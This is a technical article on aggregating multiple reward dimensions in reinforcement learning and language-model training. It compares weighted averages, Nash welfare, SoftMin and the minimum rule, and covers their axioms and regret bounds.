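# Nash welfare and SoftMin as ways of combining several rewards in training

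## Combining several rewards into one number

Nash welfare and SoftMin are two rules for combining several rewards into one number that a learning algorithm can maximise. Nash welfare is the product of the rewards. SoftMin is a smooth version of taking the lowest of them. Most training runs instead take a weighted average, which lets a high score on one reward offset a low score on another. Nash welfare comes from welfare economics, which judges a society by how well its members are doing. SoftMin is closely related to another rule from that field, which ranks societies by their worst-off member.

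### Policies and reward dimensions

A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm runs the policy, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response.

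A policy is often scored on more than one thing. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. A language model might get separate scores for accuracy, format and safety. Each score is a reward dimension, so a run of the policy ends with a list of rewards $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ instead of a single number.

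If policy A beats policy B on accuracy but loses on safety, the rewards alone don't determine which policy is better. If A is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one, A is better and is said to "Pareto-dominate" B. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and these are the efficient trade-offs. The front usually contains many policies, and training has to end at one of them, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a function that turns the list of rewards into the single number that training maximises.

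### Four aggregation rules

The arithmetic mean is the plain average. Its weighted version gives each dimension a weight $w_i \ge 0$, with the weights summing to 1:

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad A_w(r) = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

Nash welfare is the product of the rewards. Researchers often write it as the geometric mean or as a sum of logarithms:

$$N(r) = \prod_i r_i, \qquad G(r) = \Big(\prod_i r_i\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad \log N(r) = \sum_i \log r_i.$$

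For positive rewards, all three forms rank any two outcomes the same way, since taking a root or a logarithm never changes which of two numbers is larger. Their rankings can differ once training averages over many random outcomes, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the log form proportional fairness, its other common name.

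The minimum rule scores an outcome by its lowest reward, $\min_i r_i$. SoftMin smooths it:

$$S_k(r) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k r_i}\Big), \qquad k > 0.$$

The exponential $e^{-k r_i}$ is largest for the lowest reward, so low rewards dominate the sum, and more so as the sharpness $k$ grows. SoftMin approaches the arithmetic mean as $k$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $k$ grows without bound (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026, *RVPO*). RVPO uses this formula to train language models.

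The first three rules belong to one family, the power means. For positive rewards and an order $p$,

$$M_p(r) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean $M_p(r)$ equals the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, and it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ tends to 0 and the minimum as $p$ tends to minus infinity. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use the fact that $M_p(r)$ never falls as $p$ rises. So for any list of positive rewards, the minimum is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean. Montero and colleagues point out that SoftMin is the logarithm of the power mean of order $-k$ of the exponentiated rewards $e^{r_i}$. This has the practical advantage that the rewards may be negative.

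Economists call functions like these social welfare functions. They take people's utilities as inputs, and the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum are called utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare, respectively. A later section covers the axioms that characterize them. In reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues allow the "people" to be demographic groups, stakeholders in a company, or abstract differences in values. Studies in this area divide roughly into those that aggregate over groups of users and those that aggregate over reward dimensions such as accuracy and format.

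The two uses need different justifications. Hayes and colleagues warn that "objectives are not agents". They criticize work that treats competing objectives as rival agents and settles between them by a vote or a Nash equilibrium (a game-theory concept also named after John Nash but distinct from Nash welfare). Objectives can differ in importance and can interact, and a compromise between imaginary agents may not be the trade-off the user wants. At least part of this criticism also applies to welfare functions. A low formatting score isn't unfair to anybody, so using a product or a minimum over reward dimensions needs a justification other than fairness. The most plausible one is that the task needs every dimension to reach a decent level at once.

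### Compensation and collapse

Take two outcomes on two reward dimensions, a lopsided one, (0.9, 0.1), and an even one, (0.5, 0.5).

| Aggregation rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SoftMin, k = 5 | 0.235 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For the SoftMin entry, the average of $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$ and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ is about 0.309, and minus one fifth of its logarithm is 0.235. The lopsided outcome would score 0.422 with $k = 1$, close to the average reward, and 0.135 with $k = 20$, close to the minimum.

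Under the arithmetic mean, the extra 0.4 on the first dimension exactly makes up for the missing 0.4 on the second. Compensation means that a gain on one reward dimension makes up for a loss on another in the aggregate, and the rules differ in how much of it they allow. If the second reward is fixed at 0.1, the first must reach 0.9 to match (0.5, 0.5) under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean it must reach 2.5, since 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.5, which is impossible if rewards stop at 1. Under SoftMin with $k = 5$, no first reward is high enough, because the aggregate always stays below $0.1 + (\ln 2)/5 \approx 0.239$. Under the minimum, raising the first reward further leaves the aggregate at 0.1.

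Over a training run, compensation can lead to collapse, where one reward dimension falls to its lowest level, or stays there, while the aggregate rises. Suppose a policy moves from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0). The arithmetic mean rises from 0.4 to 0.45, so an algorithm that maximises it will make this move. The geometric mean and the minimum both fall to 0, and SoftMin with sharpness $k = 5$ falls to 0.136. But SoftMin doesn't protect against collapse when $k$ is small, and below about $k = 0.5$ it also rises on this move.

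### Why the weighted average is the default

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the weighted sum as the most common and straightforward way to combine objectives. Language-model training also uses weighted sums. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weights. The developers of Kimi k1.5, another language model, added a length reward with an explicit weight to its other rewards, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

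Designers use weighted sums partly for convenience and partly for a mathematical reason. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the total reward of an episode is the sum of the rewards at each step, and a weighted sum of several such totals can also be computed step by step. A designer can therefore compute one weighted number at each step and run any single-reward algorithm unchanged. This doesn't work for a product. If step one earns (1, 0) and step two earns (0, 1), the totals are (1, 1) and their product is 1, but the product at each step is 0. Hayes and colleagues show that non-linear rules in general invalidate the Bellman equation, the recursion from present to future reward that many of these algorithms rely on. The problem mostly disappears for a language model that gets all its rewards at the end of one response, because there is only one list of rewards to combine.

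Weighted averages also have familiar drawbacks. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted scalar reward the dominant practical workaround for language models, but criticises it for sensitivity to scale (a reward from 0 to 100 swamps one from 0 to 1), mismatched calibration between rewards, and gradients that pull against each other. Conflicting rewards also produce opposing gradients when they are multiplied rather than averaged. Choosing the weights is guesswork. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling the weight on power output in an energy system may not double the power, so designers tend to set weights, train, check the behaviour and adjust.

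### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Maximizing a weighted average can also rule out an efficient policy whatever the weights. Suppose a problem has exactly three policies, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are efficient, since none dominates another. With weight $w$ on the first dimension and $1 - w$ on the second, their weighted averages are $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest average. It does have the highest geometric mean and the highest minimum, since both are 0.4 for the balanced policy and 0 for the other two.

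The trouble comes from the shape of the attainable set, which contains all the reward lists that some policy can achieve. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Maximising a weighted average only finds points on the outer hull of the set, and (0.4, 0.4) lies below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) constructs such a case with deterministic policies. In experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner that tried 11 weight settings missed solutions in the non-convex parts of the front. The Chebyshev rule, a non-linear alternative that minimises the largest weighted distance to an ideal point, also left considerable gaps in one comparison, while an algorithm that tracks the whole front directly found most of the solutions. So a non-linear rule can make a solution reachable in principle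 without the learner finding it.

But a policy that tosses a coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) earns (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates (0.4, 0.4). *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the general result that if the designer allows all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), the set of attainable average rewards is convex and every efficient policy is optimal for some weights. Language models sample their responses at random, so in theory the convexity objection is much weaker for them.

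An outcome that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards for some choice of weights may only be tied for best. For example, if the possible outcomes lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights give every point the same score and any other weights give the highest score to one end, so no choice of weights singles out (0.5, 0.5). The geometric mean is highest at that point.

The other difficulty is that no single run of the coin-tossing policy produces its average outcome, since each run ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the aggregation rule applies to the long-run averages (the welfare of expected returns, or SER in the literature), the geometric mean of this policy is 0.5, higher than the 0.4 of the steady policy at (0.4, 0.4). If the rule applies to each episode before averaging (expected welfare, or ESR), the coin-tossing policy scores 0 and the steady policy still scores 0.4.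 With a weighted average, both orders always give the same result, so its users rarely have to choose between them. Hayes and colleagues suggest SER where someone runs a policy many times and cares about the total, and ESR where a single run matters, as with a patient who gets one course of treatment.

### Rewards in language-model training

Some rewards for language models come from fixed checks, such as whether an answer matches the known solution. Others come from a reward model, a network that people train on human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt $x$ and mark the better one. In the standard setup that Shen and colleagues describe, the reward model $R$ learns to make the marked choices likely under

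$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary and its scores can be negative. An average is indifferent to such a shift, but a product is not, and anyone who wants to multiply reward-model scores has to fix a zero first.

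A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and hard optimisation against it tends to find responses that score well and are bad. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

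where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This matters for comparisons between aggregation rules, because a large $\beta$ keeps every policy near the same starting point and can hide differences between the rules.

Many recent studies train with GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the form that Shen and colleagues give, response $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

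$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

The standard procedure in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) for several reward dimensions is to combine the weighted rewards and then compare the results within the group. GDPO, a later variant, instead standardises each dimension within the group before averaging. Suppose four responses to one prompt earn the reward lists below. Each column shows the responses' advantages under a different aggregation rule for $R_i$.

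| Response | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | SoftMin, k = 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | +0.90 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +0.90 | +1.41 | +1.50 | +1.51 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | −0.30 | 0 | +0.11 | +0.30 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | −1.51 | −1.41 | −1.27 | −0.90 |

For the arithmetic mean, the four aggregates are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with mean 0.35 and standard deviation about 0.166, so the lopsided response gets an advantage of (0.5 − 0.35)/0.166 ≈ 0.90. Training on the arithmetic mean would make that response more likely, by as much as the even one. The geometric mean gives it an advantage of zero, and SoftMin and the minimum give it negative advantages. A response's advantage also depends on the other responses in its group, so the lopsided response could get a positive advantage under any of the four rules if the others were worse. If all four aggregates are equal, the formula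 becomes 0/0, which implementations treat as an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

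## The product rule and the axioms behind it

Economists arrived at the product of utilities in two ways, by asking how two people should settle a bargain and how a society should rank its options. In both cases, they assumed that nobody can compare one person's units of satisfaction with another's.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on how, such as an employer and a labour union. He described each person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome and values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Preferences don't fully determine this function, because if $u$ fits them, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$. Nash fixed $b$ by assigning zero to the outcome without cooperation, which economists now call the disagreement point. The scale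 $a$ can still be chosen independently for each person.

The pairs of utilities that the two people can reach form a set $S$. Nash assumed that $S$ is bounded, includes its boundary, and is convex, since the two can always agree on a lottery between two outcomes. He then imposed three conditions on the point they settle on. It must be efficient, so that no other point in $S$ is better for both. If $S$ looks the same after the two people swap places, they must get equal utilities. If the solution for a large set $T$ lies in a smaller set $S$ inside it, it must also be the solution for $S$. This last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that removing options they didn't choose doesn't change the bargain. The solution also can't depend on the arbitrary units used to measure each person's utility, and textbooks usually list this scale invariance as a fourth axiom.

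Only one rule meets all four, which is to pick the point with the largest product $u_1 u_2$. To see why, take that point and choose each person's unit so that it becomes (1, 1). Now no point in $S$ can have $u_1 + u_2 > 2$. Suppose $(1 + x, 1 + y)$ were such a point, with $x + y > 0$. Convexity would put $(1 + tx, 1 + ty)$ in $S$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1, and its product is

$$1 + t(x + y) + t^2 xy,$$

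which exceeds 1 for small $t$, although 1 was supposed to be the largest product. So all of $S$ lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Nash drew a square that contains $S$, has one side on that line and is symmetric about the diagonal. If the square were the set of options, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives then makes (1, 1) the solution for $S$ too. The freedom to rescale does most of the work, because it turns any lopsided problem into one that fits inside a symmetric one.

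Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Using Nash's list of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60 and the sum is 17. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would lower the product to 56 but raise the sum to 18. The ranking by sum depends on the units, though. Tripling all of Jack's utilities describes the same preferences, but the sum becomes 27 if Bill gives up the ball and 26 if he keeps it, which reverses the ranking. The products become 180 and 168, in the same order as before.

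Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most criticism. Suppose two people can split a total of 1 however they like. The Nash solution is (0.5, 0.5). If a rule then caps the second person's share at 0.5, the solution stays the same, even though that person now gets the most they possibly could. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives both people the same fraction of their best possible gain. Here that is (2/3, 1/3). Training a policy this way would mean first finding how high each reward can go by itself, which the product doesn't require. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) accepts the criticism where the solution should reflect the players' bargaining power, but argues that it doesn't hold when someone outside has fixed the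 welfare function. Scale invariance then becomes the questionable axiom. Training fits the second case, because a designer picks the aggregation rule in advance and the reward dimensions don't bargain with each other.

### From choosing a bargain to ranking every outcome

Nash's rule picks one point from a set, while a training algorithm has to compare any two outcomes it meets. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, supplied a full ranking. They assumed a distinguished alternative $x_0$, the "origin", which is one of the worst states for every individual in the society, and ranked each alternative $x$ by the product of everyone's gains over it. In logarithms,

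$$W(x) = \sum_i \log\big(u_i(x) - u_i(x_0)\big).$$

Multiplying one person's utility by a constant adds the same amount to $W$ for every $x$, and an added constant cancels in the subtraction, so neither change affects the ranking. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) summarises the 1979 result as a proof that Nash welfare is the only social welfare function that satisfies the classical axioms of social choice without comparing utilities between people. The reference point $x_0$ removes the need for such comparisons. People can disagree about how bad $x_0$ is, but they must all accept it as a worst case. The two founding papers put the zero in different places. One uses the outcome of a failed negotiation, which is often much better than the worst state imaginable, the zero used in the other.

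Scale invariance also has a practical justification. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) studies systems that share a resource among users whose needs are private. If users could get more by multiplying their reported needs by ten, they would, so a mechanism that gives them no reason to lie should be scale-invariant.

### Four axioms for policies

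Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, applied the 1979 argument to policies. In their setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps and each of $n$ parties has its own reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 at every step. The value $V_i(\pi)$ is party $i$'s expected total reward under policy $\pi$. Nash welfare is the product of these values, so the expectation is taken for each party before multiplying.

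They compare Nash welfare with the minimum rule and with generalized Gini welfare, which sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum with the largest weight on the lowest.

| Axiom | Requirement | Nash welfare | Minimum rule | Generalized Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | A policy that is better for one party and worse for none ranks strictly higher | Yes | No | Yes |
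| Anonymity | Relabelling the parties changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence with neutrality | The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratios of their values, party by party | Yes | No | No |
| Continuity | If a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ranks equal to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The minimum rule violates Pareto optimality because raising a reward that isn't the lowest doesn't change the minimum. The Gini rule satisfies Pareto optimality as long as every weight is positive.

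The minimum and Gini rules both fail independence with neutrality, as Mandal and Gan show with a problem that has one state and two actions. Per step, the first policy gives the two parties (0.5, 0.5) and the second gives (0.75, 0.375). The minimum rule ranks the first policy higher. Multiplying the second party's rewards by four changes the values to (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5). Each party's ratio between the two policies stays the same, but the minimum rule now ranks the second policy higher. The Gini rule with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reverses its ranking in the same way. The product ranks the second policy higher both times, at 0.281 against 0.25 and then at 1.125 against 1.

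Theorem 5 is the uniqueness result. If every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms is an increasing function of Nash welfare. The proof goes by way of lists of positive values. For each list $x$, continuity supplies a number $F(x)$ such that giving everyone $F(x)$ ranks equal to $x$. Independence with neutrality implies that multiplying the parties' values by separate constants never changes which of two lists ranks higher. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications are shifts. A ranking that no shift can disturb has parallel, straight indifference lines, so it must come from a weighted sum of logarithms, which means that

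$$F(x) = g\Big(\prod_i x_i^{c_i}\Big)$$

for some increasing function $g$ and exponents $c_i$. (The formal version of this step is a 1976 theorem by the economist Dale Osborne.) Anonymity then forces the exponents to be equal.

The name of the second failed axiom is a bit misleading. In ordinary social choice, as *Karma Economies* states it, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires only that the ranking of two allocations depend on no rewards except those at the two. The minimum rule satisfies that but fails the stronger requirement that only ratios count, which already contains scale invariance. So Theorem 5 is a good argument for the product if the units of the different rewards aren't comparable. It gives someone who thinks they are comparable no reason to drop the minimum, because that person has no reason to accept the axiom.

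### A guaranteed share for each party

Mandal and Gan also prove a floor under what each party gets. By their Theorem 6, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives every party at least $1/n$ of its value under the max-min policy (the one that maximises the lowest value), provided that the max-min policy gives everyone something. Let $\pi^*$ be the Nash-optimal policy and shift it slightly towards any other policy $\pi$. The logarithm of the product changes at a rate of $\sum_i (V_i(\pi) - V_i(\pi^*))/V_i(\pi^*)$, which can't be positive at a maximum. Therefore

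$$\sum_i \frac{V_i(\pi)}{V_i(\pi^*)} \le n.$$

No term is negative, so each one is at most $n$. The argument doesn't require $\pi$ to be the max-min policy, so the inequality holds for every $\pi$. This includes the policy that serves party $i$ alone, so each party gets at least $1/n$ of the best it could get under any policy.

The bound is tight. Suppose there are two parties and two actions, where the first action gives rewards of (0.0001, 1) and the second gives (0.01, 0.01). The max-min policy always takes the second action. The Nash-optimal policy takes each action half the time and gives expected rewards of about (0.005, 0.505), so the first party loses about half of a very small reward while the second party's reward rises about fiftyfold. Most people would probably accept that trade between two reward dimensions, but some would refuse it between two people.

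The floor becomes a weaker safeguard quickly as the number of rewards grows. With ten rewards, a safety score could in principle be only a tenth of what was attainable. The proof also requires a convex set of policies, so that one policy can be changed gradually into another. If the only options are the fixed outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the Nash-optimal choice is (0.4, 0.4), which gives each party less than half of its best.

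### Does learning get exponentially harder with more parties?

When the designer knows exactly how actions change the state, finding the Nash-optimal policy is a concave optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. A learner that has to discover the environment makes mistakes along the way, and its regret is its total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. Mandal and Gan derive an upper bound on regret for one general algorithm and a lower bound for any learner. They conclude that regret grows exponentially with $n$ for Nash welfare but doesn't depend on $n$ for the minimum and Gini rules.

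But the rules produce scores on very different scales. Each party's value can reach $H$, so the minimum can also reach $H$, while the raw product over $n$ parties can reach $H^n$, which is 100,000 for five parties with $H = 10$. The last column below divides each bound by the range of its score, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Bound on regret | As published | Range of the score | Divided by the range |
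|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare, upper | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $H^n$ | $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Minimum and Gini, upper | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $H$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Nash welfare, lower | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ | $H^n$ | $n\,2^{-n}\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Minimum and Gini, lower | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $H$ | $\sqrt{SAT/H}$ |

The exponential growth in the published bounds is mostly an effect of the units. Dividing by $H^n$ removes it from the upper bound and leaves a factor of $n$. The lower bound even shrinks as $n$ grows, but $H^n$ is too large a divisor there, because in the hard problem behind that bound the best policy earns each party only about half of the maximum. The best attainable product is therefore on the order of $(H/2)^n$, and dividing by that gives $n\sqrt{SAT}$, which is again linear in $n$. All $n$ parties have identical rewards in this problem, so the geometric mean equals the value for one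 party, and on that scale learning is exactly as hard with ten parties as with one.

Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, object to the raw product for a similar reason. Multiplying all $N$ rewards by $c$ multiplies the product by $c^N$, and they call the product "an unnatural learning objective". They instead study the geometric mean in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. Their algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(N-1)/N}$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $T$. The average regret per round falls as $T^{-1/N}$, so halving it takes about $2^N$ times as many rounds, which is 4 times as many for two rewards and 1,024 times as many for ten.

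In the worst case, however, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of parties, because the geometric mean is very steep near zero. If nine parties' rewards equal 1 and the tenth's rises from 0 to 0.0000000001, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.1. A learner needs a great many samples to estimate a reward that precisely. The steepness goes away when every reward stays well above zero. Richer feedback also helps. If the learner sees the rewards every action would have given after each round, Zhang and colleagues get regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ (up to a logarithmic factor) with no dependence on the number of parties.

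### Rescaling a reward and moving its zero

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, and response B scores 0.5 for both. Each cell below gives the aggregate for A, then for B.

| Aggregation rule | Original rewards | Format reward × 10 | Format reward + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55, 0.50 | 1.45, 2.75 | 1.05, 1.00 |
| Product | 0.18, 0.25 | 1.8, 2.5 | 1.08, 0.75 |
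| Minimum | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 |

Multiplying the format reward by 10 reverses the arithmetic mean's ranking but doesn't change the product's. Adding 1 to the format reward instead reverses the product's ranking and keeps the mean's the same. Either change can affect the minimum's ranking. With the product, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose units for the rewards, but still has to choose a zero point for each one.

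That choice is partly a value judgement, and no axiom settles it. Suppose a language model scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for safety before training, and two candidate policies reach (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). If zero is the bottom of each scale, as in the 1979 paper, the products are 0.45 and 0.49, so the balanced policy wins. We could instead use the starting model as Nash's disagreement point and measure gains over it. The gains are (0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), with products 0.06 and 0.04, so the more accurate policy wins. Under this second choice, a policy gets no credit for accuracy the model already had, and any policy that falls below the starting model on some dimension has no valid score.

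Researchers often add an offset $c$ to every reward before multiplying. For A and B above, the products are $(0.9 + c)(0.2 + c)$ and $(0.5 + c)^2$, and A overtakes B as soon as $c$ exceeds 0.7. As $c$ grows, the product comes to rank outcomes as the plain sum does, since

$$\prod_i (r_i + c) = c^n\Big(1 + \frac{1}{c}\sum_i r_i + \cdots\Big)$$

and the omitted terms shrink faster than the sum. So an offset that looks like a technical fix also controls how much compensation the rule allows.

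*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports Nash welfare with an offset of 5 in a study of several learning agents that share a game. It uses the product to choose among finished configurations, not to train the agents. In the game Clean Up, the configuration with the highest total return harvested 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The configuration with the highest Nash welfare, 270, harvested 1,353 apples, under 4% fewer, and divided them much more evenly. In another game, Commons Harvest, the settings with the highest Nash welfare made the agents equal by cutting their production to the level of a plain baseline learner, which the paper calls the failure mode of the metric. A different offset would have changed how the metric weighs equality against output.

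### Zero and negative rewards

The product rule can violate Pareto optimality, one of its own axioms, when a value is zero. The outcomes (0, 0.1) and (0, 1) both have a product of 0, although the second is better on one dimension and worse on none. The ratios in the independence axiom are also undefined when a value is zero. Mandal and Gan's uniqueness proof covers only lists of strictly positive values, and the "yes" entries for Nash welfare in the table of axioms apply only to such lists.

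This matters in practice because zeros are common in language-model training, where a check on the final answer typically returns 1 or 0. When the answer is wrong, the product is 0 whatever the other rewards are, so differences in those rewards provide no training signal. Averaging each reward over many responses before multiplying helps, because a policy that is right 5% of the time has an accuracy of 0.05 rather than 0.

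The product isn't meaningful when rewards are negative. The outcome (−1, −1) has a product of 1 and would rank above (0.5, 0.5), and the logarithm of a negative reward is undefined. Clipping rewards at a small positive number avoids these problems, but all rewards below that threshold then count as equally bad, and the threshold is another parameter to justify.

### When the parties are reward dimensions

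The axioms were written about people, and they don't all transfer equally well to accuracy, format and safety.

Pareto optimality is a convincing axiom if more of each reward really is better. It is less convincing for a proxy such as response length, where more is better only up to a point.

The case for scale invariance among people is that nobody can check how strongly another person feels, and people may exaggerate. Neither problem arises with reward functions, and the designer sometimes knows how their units compare, as when two rewards are both fractions of tests passed. The product rule suits rewards that have a natural zero but no common unit, such as speed and the number of tasks completed. It suits reward-model scores less well because, although their units depend on how someone trained the model, their zero is arbitrary too.

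Judging changes only by their ratios can also produce odd priorities. Raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the product by 2%. Raising the share of safe responses from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the product by only about 1%, even though this change halves the number of unsafe responses.

Anonymity is the hardest axiom to defend. It expresses equal standing when applied to people, but for reward dimensions it means that 0.9 for accuracy with 0.5 for format is exactly as good as the reverse, which hardly any designer believes. A designer can also split one safety score into three nearly identical ones and so count safety three times in the product, whereas the number of people is fixed. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still keeps the axiom, under the name impartiality, as part of fairness across objectives, along with efficiency and equity. It uses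 generalized Gini welfare as its standard choice because a plain sum generally fails on equity. Impartiality is a reasonable default for a designer who has no view about which objectives matter more, but that is a weaker claim than that people have equal standing.

The natural reply is to give up anonymity and keep the rest. Mandal and Gan's proof shows what remains, because the exponents stay free until its last step. For positive values, the other three axioms lead to the weighted product

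$$\prod_i r_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on format, the outcome (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.80 and (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.56. These weights are easier to interpret than those in a weighted average because they don't depend on the rewards' units. Here a gain of roughly 4% in format offsets a 1% loss of accuracy. The argument behind Theorem 6 also works with $\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)/V_i(\pi^*) \le 1$ in place of the earlier inequality. Each dimension then gets at least a fraction $w_i$ of its best attainable value, so a weight of 0.05 on format guarantees at least 5% of format's best value.

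A single score of 0 makes the whole product 0, even if that reward has a very small positive weight. A format score of 0.01 with a weight of 0.05, by contrast, multiplies the product by 0.79.

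## The minimum rule and its smooth form

The case for the product assumes that nobody can compare one party's units with another's. The minimum rule requires some comparison, because finding the lowest reward requires knowing that 0.3 for format is worse than 0.4 for accuracy. Philosophers and economists have argued about the minimum rule since the 1970s, almost always as a rule for people's welfare. SoftMin has the same formula as a measure that economists developed separately to study income inequality.

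### Rawls's difference principle

The philosopher John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or plans, a situation he called the original position. He argued that they would choose, among other things, the difference principle, which requires economic inequalities to be "to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged members of society" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). On this view, higher pay for doctors is just if it leaves the poorest better off than any other arrangement would.

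The difference principle is narrower than the minimum rule. It covers goods such as income and wealth rather than utility, and equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it. Economists mostly dropped these restrictions and kept the idea of judging an outcome by how well off the worst-off person is.

Rawls thought it reasonable to choose by the worst case when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and the alternatives include outcomes nobody could accept. The last two conditions also apply to some reward dimensions. For example, when a language model writes a command for another program, broken syntax makes the command useless however sensible its content, whereas a middling score on every dimension may be good enough.

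### Hammond's equity axiom and leximin

The economist Peter Hammond turned the priority of the worse off into an axiom about two people. Suppose one person is better off than another in both of two outcomes, and nobody else's welfare differs between the outcomes. Hammond equity requires that the outcome with more for the worse-off person ranks at least as high, however much the better-off person loses. As Bosmans and Ooghe explain it, a transfer to the worse-off person is an improvement no matter how much is lost in the transfer. For example, the axiom allows taking 0.6 from one person to give the other 0.01, as long as the first person remains better off.

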